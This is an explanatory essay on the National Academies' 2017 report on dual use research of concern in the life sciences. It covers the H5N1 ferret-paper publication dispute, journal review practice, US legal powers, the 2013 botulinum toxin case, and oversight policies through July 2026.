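# The National Academies' 2017 report on dual use research of concern and its use in debates over AI publication and release

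## What is the report, and what prompted it?

The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* reviews how the United States handles biological research whose results someone could use to cause harm. The National Academies are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the country on science and technology. They released the report, written by a committee of twelve, on 14 September 2017. It has 21 findings and no recommendations. It examines who gets to learn of dangerous results, at what stage, and who decides. A series of disputes over whether journals should publish particular papers prompted the report, and the fiercest was about two studies of H5N1 bird flu.

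### Dual use, and why biologists needed a narrower term

During the Cold War, "dual use" meant research with both civilian and military applications, and nuclear physics was the classic example. In biology, the phrase came to mean research done for good ends that someone else could use for bad ones. A study of how a virus escapes the immune system, for example, may help both a vaccine designer and a weapon maker. Almost any other work in the life sciences could too, so the label doesn't help funders or editors choose which projects to examine.

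In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee that advises on such research, therefore proposed a smaller category, dual use research of concern, or DURC. It covers research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply. The misuse has to threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies). "Reasonably" and "directly" do most of the sorting, since almost any result might contribute to harm eventually, by some route. (A footnote in the 2017 report credits this wording to an earlier National Academies study. It is the board's own.)

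The US government tightened the definition again when it wrote DURC into policy in March 2012. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), a workshop summary from two bodies within the National Academies, reprints the text. The policy required the threat to be "significant", with "broad potential consequences", and added national security to the list of things at risk. Under the policy, agencies consider whether a project is DURC only if it involves one of 15 listed agents and toxins and can reasonably be expected to have one of seven listed effects.

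The 15 agents include the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis, along with botulinum neurotoxin and the bacteria that make it. The rest are viruses: Ebola, Marburg, the two forms of smallpox, highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 flu, and two diseases of livestock, foot-and-mouth and rinderpest. The seven kinds of experiment are those that:

1. make the agent's effects more harmful;
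2. disrupt immunity or vaccination against it without a clinical or agricultural reason;
3. help it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
4. make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. change which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. make a host population more susceptible to it;
7. recreate a listed agent that has died out.

### From the anthrax letters to the 1918 virus

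In October 2001 someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and to news organisations. The 2017 committee counted this as the only serious biosecurity incident the United States had experienced. The committee used "biosecurity" to mean keeping materials and information from people who would misuse them, and "biosafety" to mean preventing accidents. Published science had already caused unease that year, when researchers in Australia reported a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, and some readers saw such papers as a "roadmap" for terrorists.

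The National Academies gave their first full answer in 2004 in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink Report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink. The committee described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same techniques serve human betterment and bioterrorism. It argued that oversight should start at the earliest stages of research, because by the time a scientist submits a manuscript, colleagues and conference audiences may already know much of what is in it. It also argued that scientists should run any check at the point of publication themselves, voluntarily. Later debates kept returning to both positions. The committee also endorsed NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive under which federally funded fundamental research stays unrestricted unless the government classifies it.

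The government founded the NSABB in response. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council give 2004 as the founding year, while the 2017 report gives 2005, the year the board first met. Officials soon asked the board to review a paper that *Science* was about to publish on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. The office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services had raised concerns about the paper. The board favoured publication but wanted the scientists to say more about the benefits for public health. *Science* ran the paper with an editorial but, according to the National Academies, without the changes the board wanted.

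### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. It does not pass easily from person to person, and before 2011 scientists were unsure whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Experiments like these, which give an organism new or stronger properties, are called gain-of-function research.

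In the autumn of 2011, the government asked the NSABB to assess Fouchier's manuscript, submitted to *Science*, and Kawaoka's, submitted to *Nature*. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted a way to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice on as non-binding, and NIH announced it on 20 December.

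A month later the authors and other flu researchers agreed to suspend certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days. On 31 January 2012, 22 members of the board explained their reasoning in *Science*. They called their recommendation "unprecedented" for the life sciences and judged the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude". They compared the moment to the 1970s, when biologists paused work on recombinant DNA until they could agree how to do it safely.

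The advice did not last long. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read both the full and the redacted versions. They preferred full disclosure and concluded that redaction was not workable for these two papers. Some critics thought that inviting so many flu virologists had decided the outcome in advance. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented further data at the meeting and then revised their manuscripts. Meanwhile, Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board, on the advice of counsel, that it had no authority to redact anything.

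The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

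Both sides of that split agreed on the need for better policy and for a secure way to share sensitive results, but they disagreed about how dangerous and how useful the data were. The majority held that the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air, so the data would not help an attacker in the near term. It also expected the data to improve surveillance of the virus in the wild, and feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information they needed. The minority read Fouchier's paper as "immediately and directly enabling". It doubted that laboratory mutations would match those that arose in the wild, and pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in real time anyway.

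The National Academies committee later attributed the board's reversal to further discussion, new information about the research, and the government's inability to make anyone withhold the redacted material. The majority's published reasons do not include the last of these. Kawaoka, quoted in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, credited a better understanding of what the work offered public health. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. But the two votes were on different texts, so the reversal is weak evidence that the original advice was mistaken.

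Collins and the health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper, with Imai as first author, on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's, with Herfst as first author, on 22 June. The 2017 report lists the journals correctly in its table of reviewed manuscripts but swaps them in a footnote.

### New rules and a funding pause

The 2012 DURC policy came out of the same dispute. The government launched it a day before the board announced its reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. It told federal agencies to review the life-science projects they conducted or funded, identify any DURC, weigh its risks against its benefits, and work with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risks. A plan could change an experiment's design, add safety measures, or settle how and when to communicate the results. If the plan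 was not enough, an agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the work, or withdraw funding.

A second policy, issued in September 2014, required each research institution it covered to have a review body that would assess projects, write the risk plans and report to the funder. Neither policy applied to laboratories at institutions that took no federal money.

In the summer of 2014, several federal laboratories had serious biosafety lapses, and concern shifted from the risk that someone might copy a dangerous experiment toward the risk that a pathogen might escape by accident. That October, the White House paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was still in force when the 2017 report appeared.

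### The committee and its charge

Richard Meserve, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, and Harold Varmus, a professor at Weill Cornell Medicine, co-chaired the committee. The other ten members came mostly from microbiology, epidemiology and law. Three private foundations (Sloan, Moore and Burroughs Wellcome) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation paid for the study. Varmus said in KPBS's *Efforts To Prevent Misuse Of Biomedical Research Fall Short* that the bird flu episode had "definitely" helped to start the discussion, and he also pointed to new techniques for editing genes and building synthetic organisms.

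The committee heard invited speakers in New York in July 2016, among them editors from *Nature*, *eLife* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It also commissioned seven papers on subjects including biosafety, export controls, international governance and how a national weapons laboratory handles sensitive information. Their authors presented them at a public workshop in Washington in January 2017.

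Two committee members, Arturo Casadevall and Claire Fraser, had signed the board's January 2012 article defending redaction of the H5N1 papers. Michael Imperiale, David Relman and Joseph Kanabrocki, who wrote or co-wrote two of the commissioned papers, had signed it too. The committee therefore had first-hand knowledge of how the board had worked, but it was not made up entirely of outsiders to the affair.

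The committee's task was to review DURC policy and possible ways of managing the spread of findings, while balancing scientific openness and national security. With the sponsors' encouragement, it took "dissemination" broadly, as a spectrum that runs from the idea for an experiment to a journal article. In between come the funding decision, the work itself, talk among colleagues, conference presentations, teaching, and drafts or preprints (papers posted online before peer review). On this view, a journal editor sees a result late, after many other people could have passed it on.

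*Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017), the National Academies' press release for the study, states that the committee was not asked to make recommendations. The committee wrote that it hoped to give policymakers "baseline information for further deliberation". It named options, such as more training for scientists, uniform responsibilities for publishers and international harmonisation of policy, but conceded that some would be contentious. A few findings come close to advice. The sixth, for instance, is that intervening early in research is more appropriate than intervening at publication, and likely to be more effective. This is a judgment about where oversight works best, and anyone who cites it as a proposal for a particular rule goes beyond what the committee wrote.

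### The 21 findings

The committee grouped its findings under four headings.

| Heading | Findings | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1–3 | A solid US safety record, though on incomplete data; much attention to biosecurity policy; concern about excessive limits on the flow of information |
| US government policy | 4–10 | Fragmented rules that miss research outside federally funded institutions; a DURC definition too narrow in some places and too broad in others; constitutional limits on restricting speech; no international body giving the problem systematic attention |
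| Mechanisms and processes | 11–16 | No systematic way for journal editors to get government advice; no shared policy among journals; an NSABB with a limited mandate and no legal power to restrict information |
| Education and training | 17–21 | Little awareness of biosecurity among most life scientists; patchy training; too little sharing of lessons from past cases |

The National Academies committee concluded that, "despite decades of effort", there was little consensus, in the United States or abroad, on how to deal with the conduct and dissemination of dual use research of concern. It blamed the lack of an international commitment, the government's trouble making effective policies, and the absence of an agreed framework for assessing risk, uncertainty and benefit. A more basic difficulty is that experts hold "fundamentally divergent views" about the nature of the biosecurity threat.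 Two people who disagree about whether anyone would or could use a paper to build a weapon will probably disagree about whether to publish it, whatever procedure they follow.

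## How well did publication review work, and what powers stood behind it?

Publication review checks, before a result becomes public, whether someone could misuse it. It has almost never stopped a paper. Between 2005 and 2012 federal agencies sent the NSABB six manuscripts, and journals published all of them. Two were the H5N1 studies. The National Academies committee lists the other four as two papers on the 1918 flu virus, a comparison of smallpox genomes, and a report on an anthrax vaccine that protected guinea pigs. The board mostly asked for better explanation in these four, such as more about the public health benefits or the safety measures. It found the anthrax paper scientifically weak and thought that fixing the science would probably remove the dual use concern too.

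One well-known dispute bypassed the board. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish a mathematical model of a botulinum attack on the US milk supply when an assistant secretary of health wrote to raise concerns. The journal delayed the paper, and its representatives met with officials. The Academy's council then decided to publish the accepted version with a commentary by the Academy's president. The 2021 article *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that later disputes over an H7N1 flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox also ended in publication.

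### What journals found when they looked

Journals' own counts also show that editors flagged few manuscripts. Rappert (2014) collected several of these counts in *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after 2003, editors chose three for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for that reason. In 2017 the microbiology society told the National Academies committee that it had rejected no manuscripts solely over DURC. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, told the committee that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had needed a technical assessment, and that the journal had rejected none because of risk.

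Most journals had no procedure for such papers. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals and published the results in 2011. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 percent, about a dozen, had a written policy on dual use research, and 5.8 percent had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on the survey, mentions one editor who had handled such manuscripts without ever having heard the term "dual use", and another who seemed to think that a dual use policy meant running two kinds of peer review. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, 11 had some experience of biosecurity review and none had ever refused a paper on those grounds, but three quarters of those surveyed agreed that editors have a duty to consider the risk.

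In June 2017 a White House official told the National Academies committee that no government agency had reported a voluntary redaction under the 2012 DURC policy.

Review can also change papers without rejecting or formally redacting them. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, describes editors persuading authors on several occasions to remove or change details. Some scientists also hold back before any editor is involved, and no journal's figures would include those decisions. Rappert cites a 2007 survey in which nearly one in six respondents had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 percent of the people approached completed the survey, so the true share could be much lower.

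### Little danger, or danger that nobody notices?

Some people take the small numbers as a sign that there is little dangerous research to find, while others suspect that reviewers miss it. The National Academies committee said it was difficult to judge which view was right, because nobody collects figures across journals on the papers that editors reject or alter over dual use concerns.

Better records would show how many papers editors rejected, but not how many risky papers they missed. To estimate that, people who understand both the biology and the likely attackers would have to reassess a sample of published papers, and they might disagree.

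Rappert offers several reasons why reviewers might flag few papers even if the danger were real. They judge one paper at a time, and most papers add a small step to earlier work, so it is easy to argue that the harm was already possible. They tend to assume that research is beneficial but ask for evidence that it is risky. Few of them know what hostile groups want or could do.

The absence of known attacks based on published papers doesn't prove that publishing them is safe. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, in their paper for the National Academies committee, compared relying on that absence to dismissing, in 2000, the risk that hijackers would fly an airliner into a building. The comparison is fair up to a point, because a short period without attacks is poor evidence about rare disasters. But one could defend almost any restriction with the same argument, and it doesn't help in deciding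 which papers to worry about.

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what gets through by examining bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. The study searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for agents, techniques and policy terms drawn from US and international control lists, and found 2,361 matches. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000 matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, in three separate runs. A paper was flagged if its average on any criterion reached 3. The model flagged 232 papers, 114 of them on criteria for DURC.

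If the unscored papers resembled the scored ones, there would be about 270 DURC flags in the whole collection, or one preprint in 200. The Nature Publishing Group had flagged far fewer, about one submission in 2,600, but a flag from the model is much weaker evidence than a flag from an editor. The model saw no methods sections, where most of the usable detail would be, and no experts checked its judgments on a large scale. Its scores also varied between runs and did not reach the usual standard for reliable agreement on any of the 17 criteria. When Sharma and colleagues used a second model, the average score on the keyword-selected papers fell from 1.16 to 0.19. The study is good evidence that work on these subjects often appears openly without a journal editor having seen it, but it does not show how much of that work is dangerous.

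### Where an editor could turn for advice

An editor who did notice a worrying paper had few places to take it. Carrie Wolinetz of NIH told the National Academies committee that if a researcher who knew nothing of the policies googled "DURC" and emailed the agency, the manuscript could pass through various internal and interagency groups and might, depending on its contents, end up with the NSABB. She expected this to be so rare that she doubted a formal process was worth creating.

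Most of the committee's findings on this point (11 to 16) describe gaps. Neither editors nor researchers outside federally funded institutions had a systematic source of government advice, and journals had no shared policy. Scientists had few standing links with the security agencies, apart from the NSABB and a network of FBI coordinators. The committee also found that DURC oversight gave institutions neither high-level review nor a way to learn from one another's practice, both of which were available under the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the NIH body set up to oversee genetic engineering.

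The NSABB could in principle have filled many of these gaps, but the government had narrowed its role. The board's original charter let it advise on specific experiments that were novel or especially complex. The April 2012 version, issued just after the H5N1 votes, removed that role and let the board advise on publication only in narrow circumstances. This makes the total of six manuscripts harder to interpret, because the board then had much less room to review others. No national body existed to help journals with these decisions, and Imperiale and Casadevall, both former board members, repeated their call for one in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018).

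### The legal powers and their gaps

Behind the advice stood several legal powers, which the committee called fragmented (finding 4). Each covered some cases and left others open.

Under NSDD-189, the 1985 directive, classification is the only way to restrict federally funded fundamental research unless a statute provides otherwise. The directive, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006), tells agencies to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant. The timing matters because a finished result is much harder to classify when an open laboratory has produced it and colleagues already know about it. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, with exceptions for nuclear weapons information and certain patent applications but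 no similar exception for biology.

The directive leaves no category between classified and unrestricted research. The Corson Report of 1982, the National Academies study that led to the directive, had described a small "gray area" of research that might need limits short of classification, but the Reagan administration did not adopt the idea. Imperiale and Relman argued that some biology belongs in that gray area.

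An agency that funds research can attach conditions to its grants. Under many grants for unclassified work, scientists who think their results should be classified must limit the spread of those results and contact the government, so it is up to the scientist to start the process. The DURC policies gave agencies more say over publication, but only at institutions that took federal funds (finding 5). The committee could not tell whether anyone who broke the rules would face a penalty beyond losing that funding.

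Two sets of export controls apply to pathogens and to technical information about them. The Commerce Department's list includes all 15 DURC agents. Since the end of 2016, the State Department's rules, known as ITAR, have covered only the most sensitive pathogens that have effectively been turned into weapons. Sharing controlled information with a foreign scientist can count as an export even inside a US laboratory, but a conversation between two US citizens in the United States does not count (finding 10).

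Both sets of rules exempt fundamental research that scientists share openly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption holds only if the work is not subject to government review before publication. This gives researchers an odd incentive to publish everything, because accepting restrictions may bring their work under export control, while publishing it all can free it from the Commerce rules, however sensitive the content. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, two lawyers who advised the National Academies committee, warned that stricter controls might lead scientists to skip security review and publish quickly.

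The First Amendment strongly limits what the government can do about research it did not fund (finding 8). The government has more leeway over research it did fund, though its authority there may also be constrained.

It remains unclear how strong those limits are. In September 2016 a federal appeals court considered whether the State Department could use ITAR to stop an American from posting unclassified, privately produced design files for guns that anyone with a 3-D printer could make. The court sided with the department by two votes to one, holding that the interest in national security outweighed the plaintiff's "very strong constitutional rights". ITAR exempted information in the public domain, but its eight recognised ways of putting information there did not include posting it online. The exemption would probably have applied if the same data had been on paper in a public library.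 The dissenting judge thought the restriction violated the First Amendment.

The court decided only whether to suspend the restriction while the lawsuit continued. In 2018 the State Department settled the case and agreed to let the files go online, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. The case therefore did not resolve the constitutional question. It also has limited relevance to biology, because most pathogens fall under the Commerce rules, which do allow researchers to publish on the internet.

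### One manuscript, three sources of money

Suppose a team finds a change that lets a highly pathogenic bird flu virus escape an existing vaccine and wants to publish the finding. Under the rules the committee reviewed in 2017, the US government's options depended mostly on who had funded the work and where the team was.

If NIH had funded the team at an American university, the project should have come up for review before there was a paper, because it combined a listed agent with a listed effect. The university's review body would have drawn up a plan to reduce the risks, which could have covered where and when the team published. NIH could have asked the team to leave out the crucial mutation. If the team had refused, NIH could have withdrawn the funding or sought to have the work classified, but it could not have ordered a journal to drop the paper.

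Now suppose that a private foundation had paid, and that the laboratory belonged to an institution with no federal money. The DURC policies would not apply. The government would not own the results and so could not normally classify them, and a ban on publication would face a First Amendment challenge. The team might need an export licence to email unpublished data to a colleague abroad. It could also post the entire paper online, after which the Commerce rules would no longer cover the contents. Officials could still ring the editor and ask for a delay, as they did over the milk paper. (At a university that did receive federal funds, the 2014 policy could cover the project even if a foundation had paid for it.)

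US policy would not cover a foreign team without US funding, and US export controls do not restrict information coming into the country. The team's own government might have more power. The Netherlands, for example, used export controls to oversee the release of Ron Fouchier's H5N1 results. Fouchier's team in Rotterdam also had NIH funding, so US grant terms applied to it too.

### The dispute over redaction with controlled access

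The H5N1 affair made many people want an option between full publication and classification. One such option was redaction with controlled access, in which a journal prints a paper without its sensitive details and approved readers can get the rest. The NSABB had wanted this arrangement from the start, and even as it cleared the two papers, it urged the government to develop one "expeditiously".

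The World Health Organization's consultation had rejected redacting the H5N1 papers and sharing the details confidentially, on practical grounds. No system existed for sending the details to scientists and health officials around the world while keeping them secret. Redaction might also have hidden little, because the teams had used no novel methods and a knowledgeable reader could work out what was missing. The participants accepted that such a system might be useful for other research in future, if countries could first agree on security, access, governance and liability.

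*Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Campbell also asked the National Academies committee who would hold the data, who would decide which readers qualified, and how anything sent to a university or public health laboratory could stay confidential. He argued that nobody can check or build on a result when its key data are missing, and that uncertainty about publishing might put young scientists off the field. One of the H5N1 teams worked in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no body was able and willing to decide who should see the full text of the papers.

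Imperiale and Relman accepted that nobody could keep such information secret forever, but thought delay was still worthwhile. Relman described a system that would get the details quickly to people who could use them to reduce the danger, slow everyone else's access, and release everything once the danger had passed. A standing group drawn from science, policy, security and the public would run the process, and scientific societies might hold the data. This partly answers Campbell's questions about who holds the data and who decides. It doesn't explain how hundreds of laboratories would keep a secret, though a system meant only to delay access could tolerate some leaks.

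Others at the committee's workshop wanted to put the effort into countermeasures instead of secrecy, and pointed out that other countries were now funding and publishing similar work. Delaying publication helps if vaccine and antitoxin developers have the data and potential attackers don't, but it may leave everyone worse prepared if the developers don't have the data either.

### The botulinum toxin of 2013

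Publication review faced a real test in October 2013, when researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in over 40 years. Available antitoxins had failed to neutralise it in mice. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish the work without the toxin's genetic sequence, which someone could have used to make the toxin, and planned to add the sequence once there was an antitoxin. Its deputy editor told Helen Branswell of *Scientific American* that the discovery was important enough to announce promptly. Fouchier asked why the team couldn't wait for an antitoxin before publishing. Relman, in CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, hoped that it would be a "valuable test case" for limited communication.

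The Californian team consulted federal agencies before withholding the sequence, but Korch (2014) denied that there had been any official recommendation to withhold it, in a letter to the journal titled *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*.

Access to the strain and its sequence soon became the main problem. WGBH's *Who's Protecting Whom from Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that the laboratory had refused to share either with key government agencies and outside experts. A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute said that having the information two years earlier would have given his colleagues "a jump on things". Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Hannover, said that when he asked for the sequence, Stephen Arnon of the Californian team told him to google Iran and botulinum toxin.

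The toxin looked less alarming once other scientists could study it. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that existing antitoxin against type A botulism neutralised it. The Food and Drug Administration knew of the early results when its scientists published the sequence in December 2014, according to CIDRAP News' *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*. That month Robert Tauxe of the CDC said that the toxin was no new threat. KRCU (2014) reported complaints that secrecy had prevented independent checks. But the original worry had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reports that antitoxins were between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against the new toxin than against standard toxins.

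Imperiale and Casadevall defended withholding the sequence as responsible given what people knew in 2013, but acknowledged that it delayed verification and any work on countermeasures. Opponents of redaction can often use the case, and it supports Campbell's worry about who qualifies for access. But the California scientists who had found the toxin decided on access themselves, so the case is weaker evidence against the system that Relman and Imperiale had in mind. In that system, a broader group would have decided, and the army and CDC laboratories would have been obvious candidates for access.

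## Is earlier review better, and what has US policy tried since 2017?

Nearly all of these disputes began with a finished result, which the National Academies committee thought was usually too late to act. In Finding 6, the committee favoured acting early, by which it meant before an experiment starts, or during the work if something unusual turns up. A funder can then still refuse or withdraw the money, ask for a plan to reduce the risks, or have the work classified.

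### The case for acting early

The H5N1 results spread as the Fink Report had warned. Ron Fouchier described the ferret experiments at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the NSABB saw the paper. In the milk-supply dispute, the journal had already sent reporters embargoed proofs of the paper when the health official's letter arrived. Preprints leave even less time for review. Inder Verma of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asked the committee what anyone should do about papers that are public before an outsider has reviewed them.

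Scientists also depend on publications for jobs and grants, so a restriction at the end of a project can waste years of their work. The committee saw this as a strong disincentive to impose such a restriction. Michael Imperiale added that editors and reviewers lack the training to spot DURC, and he thought it unfair to expect them to screen for it. He wanted funders to identify such projects at the start and plan for them.

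Early review can also deal with accidents. A journal can do nothing about a virus that escaped a year before the manuscript arrived.

But early review can also block useful research. Redaction leaves a result in the hands of a few people, whereas refusing a grant may mean that nobody gets it, including vaccine developers. Reviewers of a proposal also have to guess what an experiment will produce, and some will refuse work that would have turned out harmless. The finding is a reasonable judgment, but nobody has tested whether early review prevents more harm than it causes. That is hard to measure because nobody can observe the results of experiments that didn't take place.

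### Results that nobody planned

Early review would have worked well for the H5N1 papers, because a grant reviewer could have seen the problem in the proposals. By 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services required a department-level review before it funded work expected to produce H5N1 viruses like those in the papers.

By contrast, no reviewer could have found the result of the 2001 mousepox experiment in a proposal. The Australian team was trying to make mice infertile, as a form of pest control, and did not expect its virus to kill vaccinated animals. The same is true of the new botulinum toxin, which Californian scientists found while studying bacteria from a baby with botulism.

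The committee's finding also covers unusual results that appear during the work, but the scientist doing the work then has to notice the danger and know whom to tell. Finding 17 is that most life scientists have little awareness of biosecurity. Their training rarely covers it unless they work with the most tightly regulated pathogens, and even that training is mostly about biosafety. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the committee that few colleagues in a highly regarded department knew of the NSABB, and that one could succeed in research "with essentially no engagement with this issue". This was his impression of one department, but it fits the committee's broader finding.

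Surprise results are therefore the best argument for keeping some check at publication. Even the Fink committee, which emphasized early oversight, thought review at publication could add further protection, because publication spreads a result most widely.

A late check can also raise false alarms. Some people told the 2017 committee that the mousepox work and a botulinum paper were less useful for causing harm than they first seemed, and that this became clear only because a wide range of experts could read them.

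### A list both too narrow and too broad

Early review also needs a rule about which projects to examine. The 2012 and 2014 policies used fixed lists of agents and experiments. The committee found that these policies missed concerns in several fields, including synthetic biology, genome editing, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), neuroscience, computational modelling and the isolation of new microbes and toxins (Finding 7). It also found that the policies might restrict some work on listed agents and potential pandemic pathogens more than security required.

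The milk-supply paper is a good example of what the list missed. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu built a mathematical model of how botulinum toxin would spread through a contaminated milk supply, and used it to estimate how many people an attack could poison and which defences would help. They needed no laboratory or toxin. Botulinum toxin was later put on the list of 15, but modelling a dairy supply doesn't make the toxin more harmful or have any of the other six effects. A funder following the 2012 policy would have had no reason to stop the project, even though a senior health official found the result alarming. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, suggested that the NSABB use the paper as a case study.

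Expanding the list would catch more work like this but also more harmless research, and the list would always lag behind the science. Imperiale asked the committee, "What about technologies that we haven't thought of yet?"

### Remedies other than a longer list

The standing group of experts that Imperiale and David Relman favoured could judge a case that no list covered, but only if somebody referred the case to it.

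Stearns wanted to start with scientists who would recognise problems in their own work as part of doing research responsibly. Joseph Kanabrocki of the University of Chicago also favoured training and codes of conduct. The committee found that some institutions handling dangerous pathogens already ran effective programmes, some of which covered biosecurity, and thought that extending them beyond particular pathogens could help (finding 19). Training is probably the only remedy that can help on the day a surprise result appears. But a code of conduct does little when a scientist disagrees that the work is dangerous, and many of these disputes were between well-informed people.

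Sam Weiss Evans of Harvard objected to a fixed line between science and security. On this view, people work out what counts as a security concern as the science and the threats change, so any line will need redrawing. This is a fair criticism of the list of 15 agents, but it is less helpful to a university administrator who must decide soon whether a grant application needs a form.

### From the 2017 framework to the 2025 order

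In December 2017, three months after the committee's report, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for funding research expected to create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", and NIH lifted the 2014 funding pause. The framework covered pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and in which laboratory work had increased one or both properties. A panel from across the department would review such projects before NIH could fund them.

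This put early review into practice for the most worrying experiments and relied on a description of the danger instead of a list of agents. But it applied only to research funded by that department, and the description was narrow. In 2023 the NSABB warned that too much emphasis on pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead reviewers to overlook some research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. A virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still kill many people if it spreads easily enough.

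In May 2024 the White House science office announced a single policy for DURC and pandemic pathogens, to take effect a year later. It divided the research into two categories. Category 1 was DURC, with a much longer list of agents than before. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. NIH-funded projects in Category 2 also needed approval from a department-level committee, according to a summary from COGR, an association of research universities. The policy covered projects from proposal to publication, including privately funded work at institutions that took federal money.

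The 2024 policy also addressed computational work, which finding 7 had described as a gap. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee *in silico* research (done entirely on computers) that could produce models for designing a pandemic pathogen or a new toxin.

President Trump ordered a replacement for the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In a June notice, which the University of Maine relayed to its researchers, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or places with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy arrived. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

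### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced all the earlier policies, from 2012 to 2024, and dropped the list of agents. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, whatever the biological agent, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

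Those seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 DURC policy, but they now help decide which projects to stop rather than which ones agencies should review. The 2012 wording made an exception for experiments that disrupted immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason. The new wording drops that exception, although a footnote calls for weighing the potential benefit to vaccines and treatments against the harm. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

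Research that only might produce one of the outcomes can still receive funding after a single independent body reviews it. Before applying, scientists must declare in writing whether their project falls under the definitions. If it might, they and a review panel at their institution weigh its risks and benefits, then draw up a plan to change the experiment so that it stays outside the ban. The independent body advises the funder, ideally within 90 days, and can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern.

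The body's membership is a little like that of the group Imperiale and Relman wanted, with experts in microbiology, ethics, public health and national security. But its job is to review grant proposals, and it has no role in deciding who may read a sensitive result.

The government has also tried to address unexpected results. Scientists whose federally funded work may have crossed into the banned category must stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. If they fail to "recognize and report" it, they can lose their funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. This rule is much stronger than anything in the policies the 2017 committee reviewed, and it punishes scientists for missing a danger that, by the committee's account, few of them have learned to recognize. The policy does require annual training, which partly closes the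 gap in finding 17.

Halting an experiment can't undo a surprising result it has already produced. The government left publication of such results largely to the journals, which "should consider" setting up review procedures for these papers. Funders can require scientists to alert a publisher before they submit a manuscript. Editors still have no official source of advice and journals still have no shared policy, two of the gaps that the committee identified in 2017.

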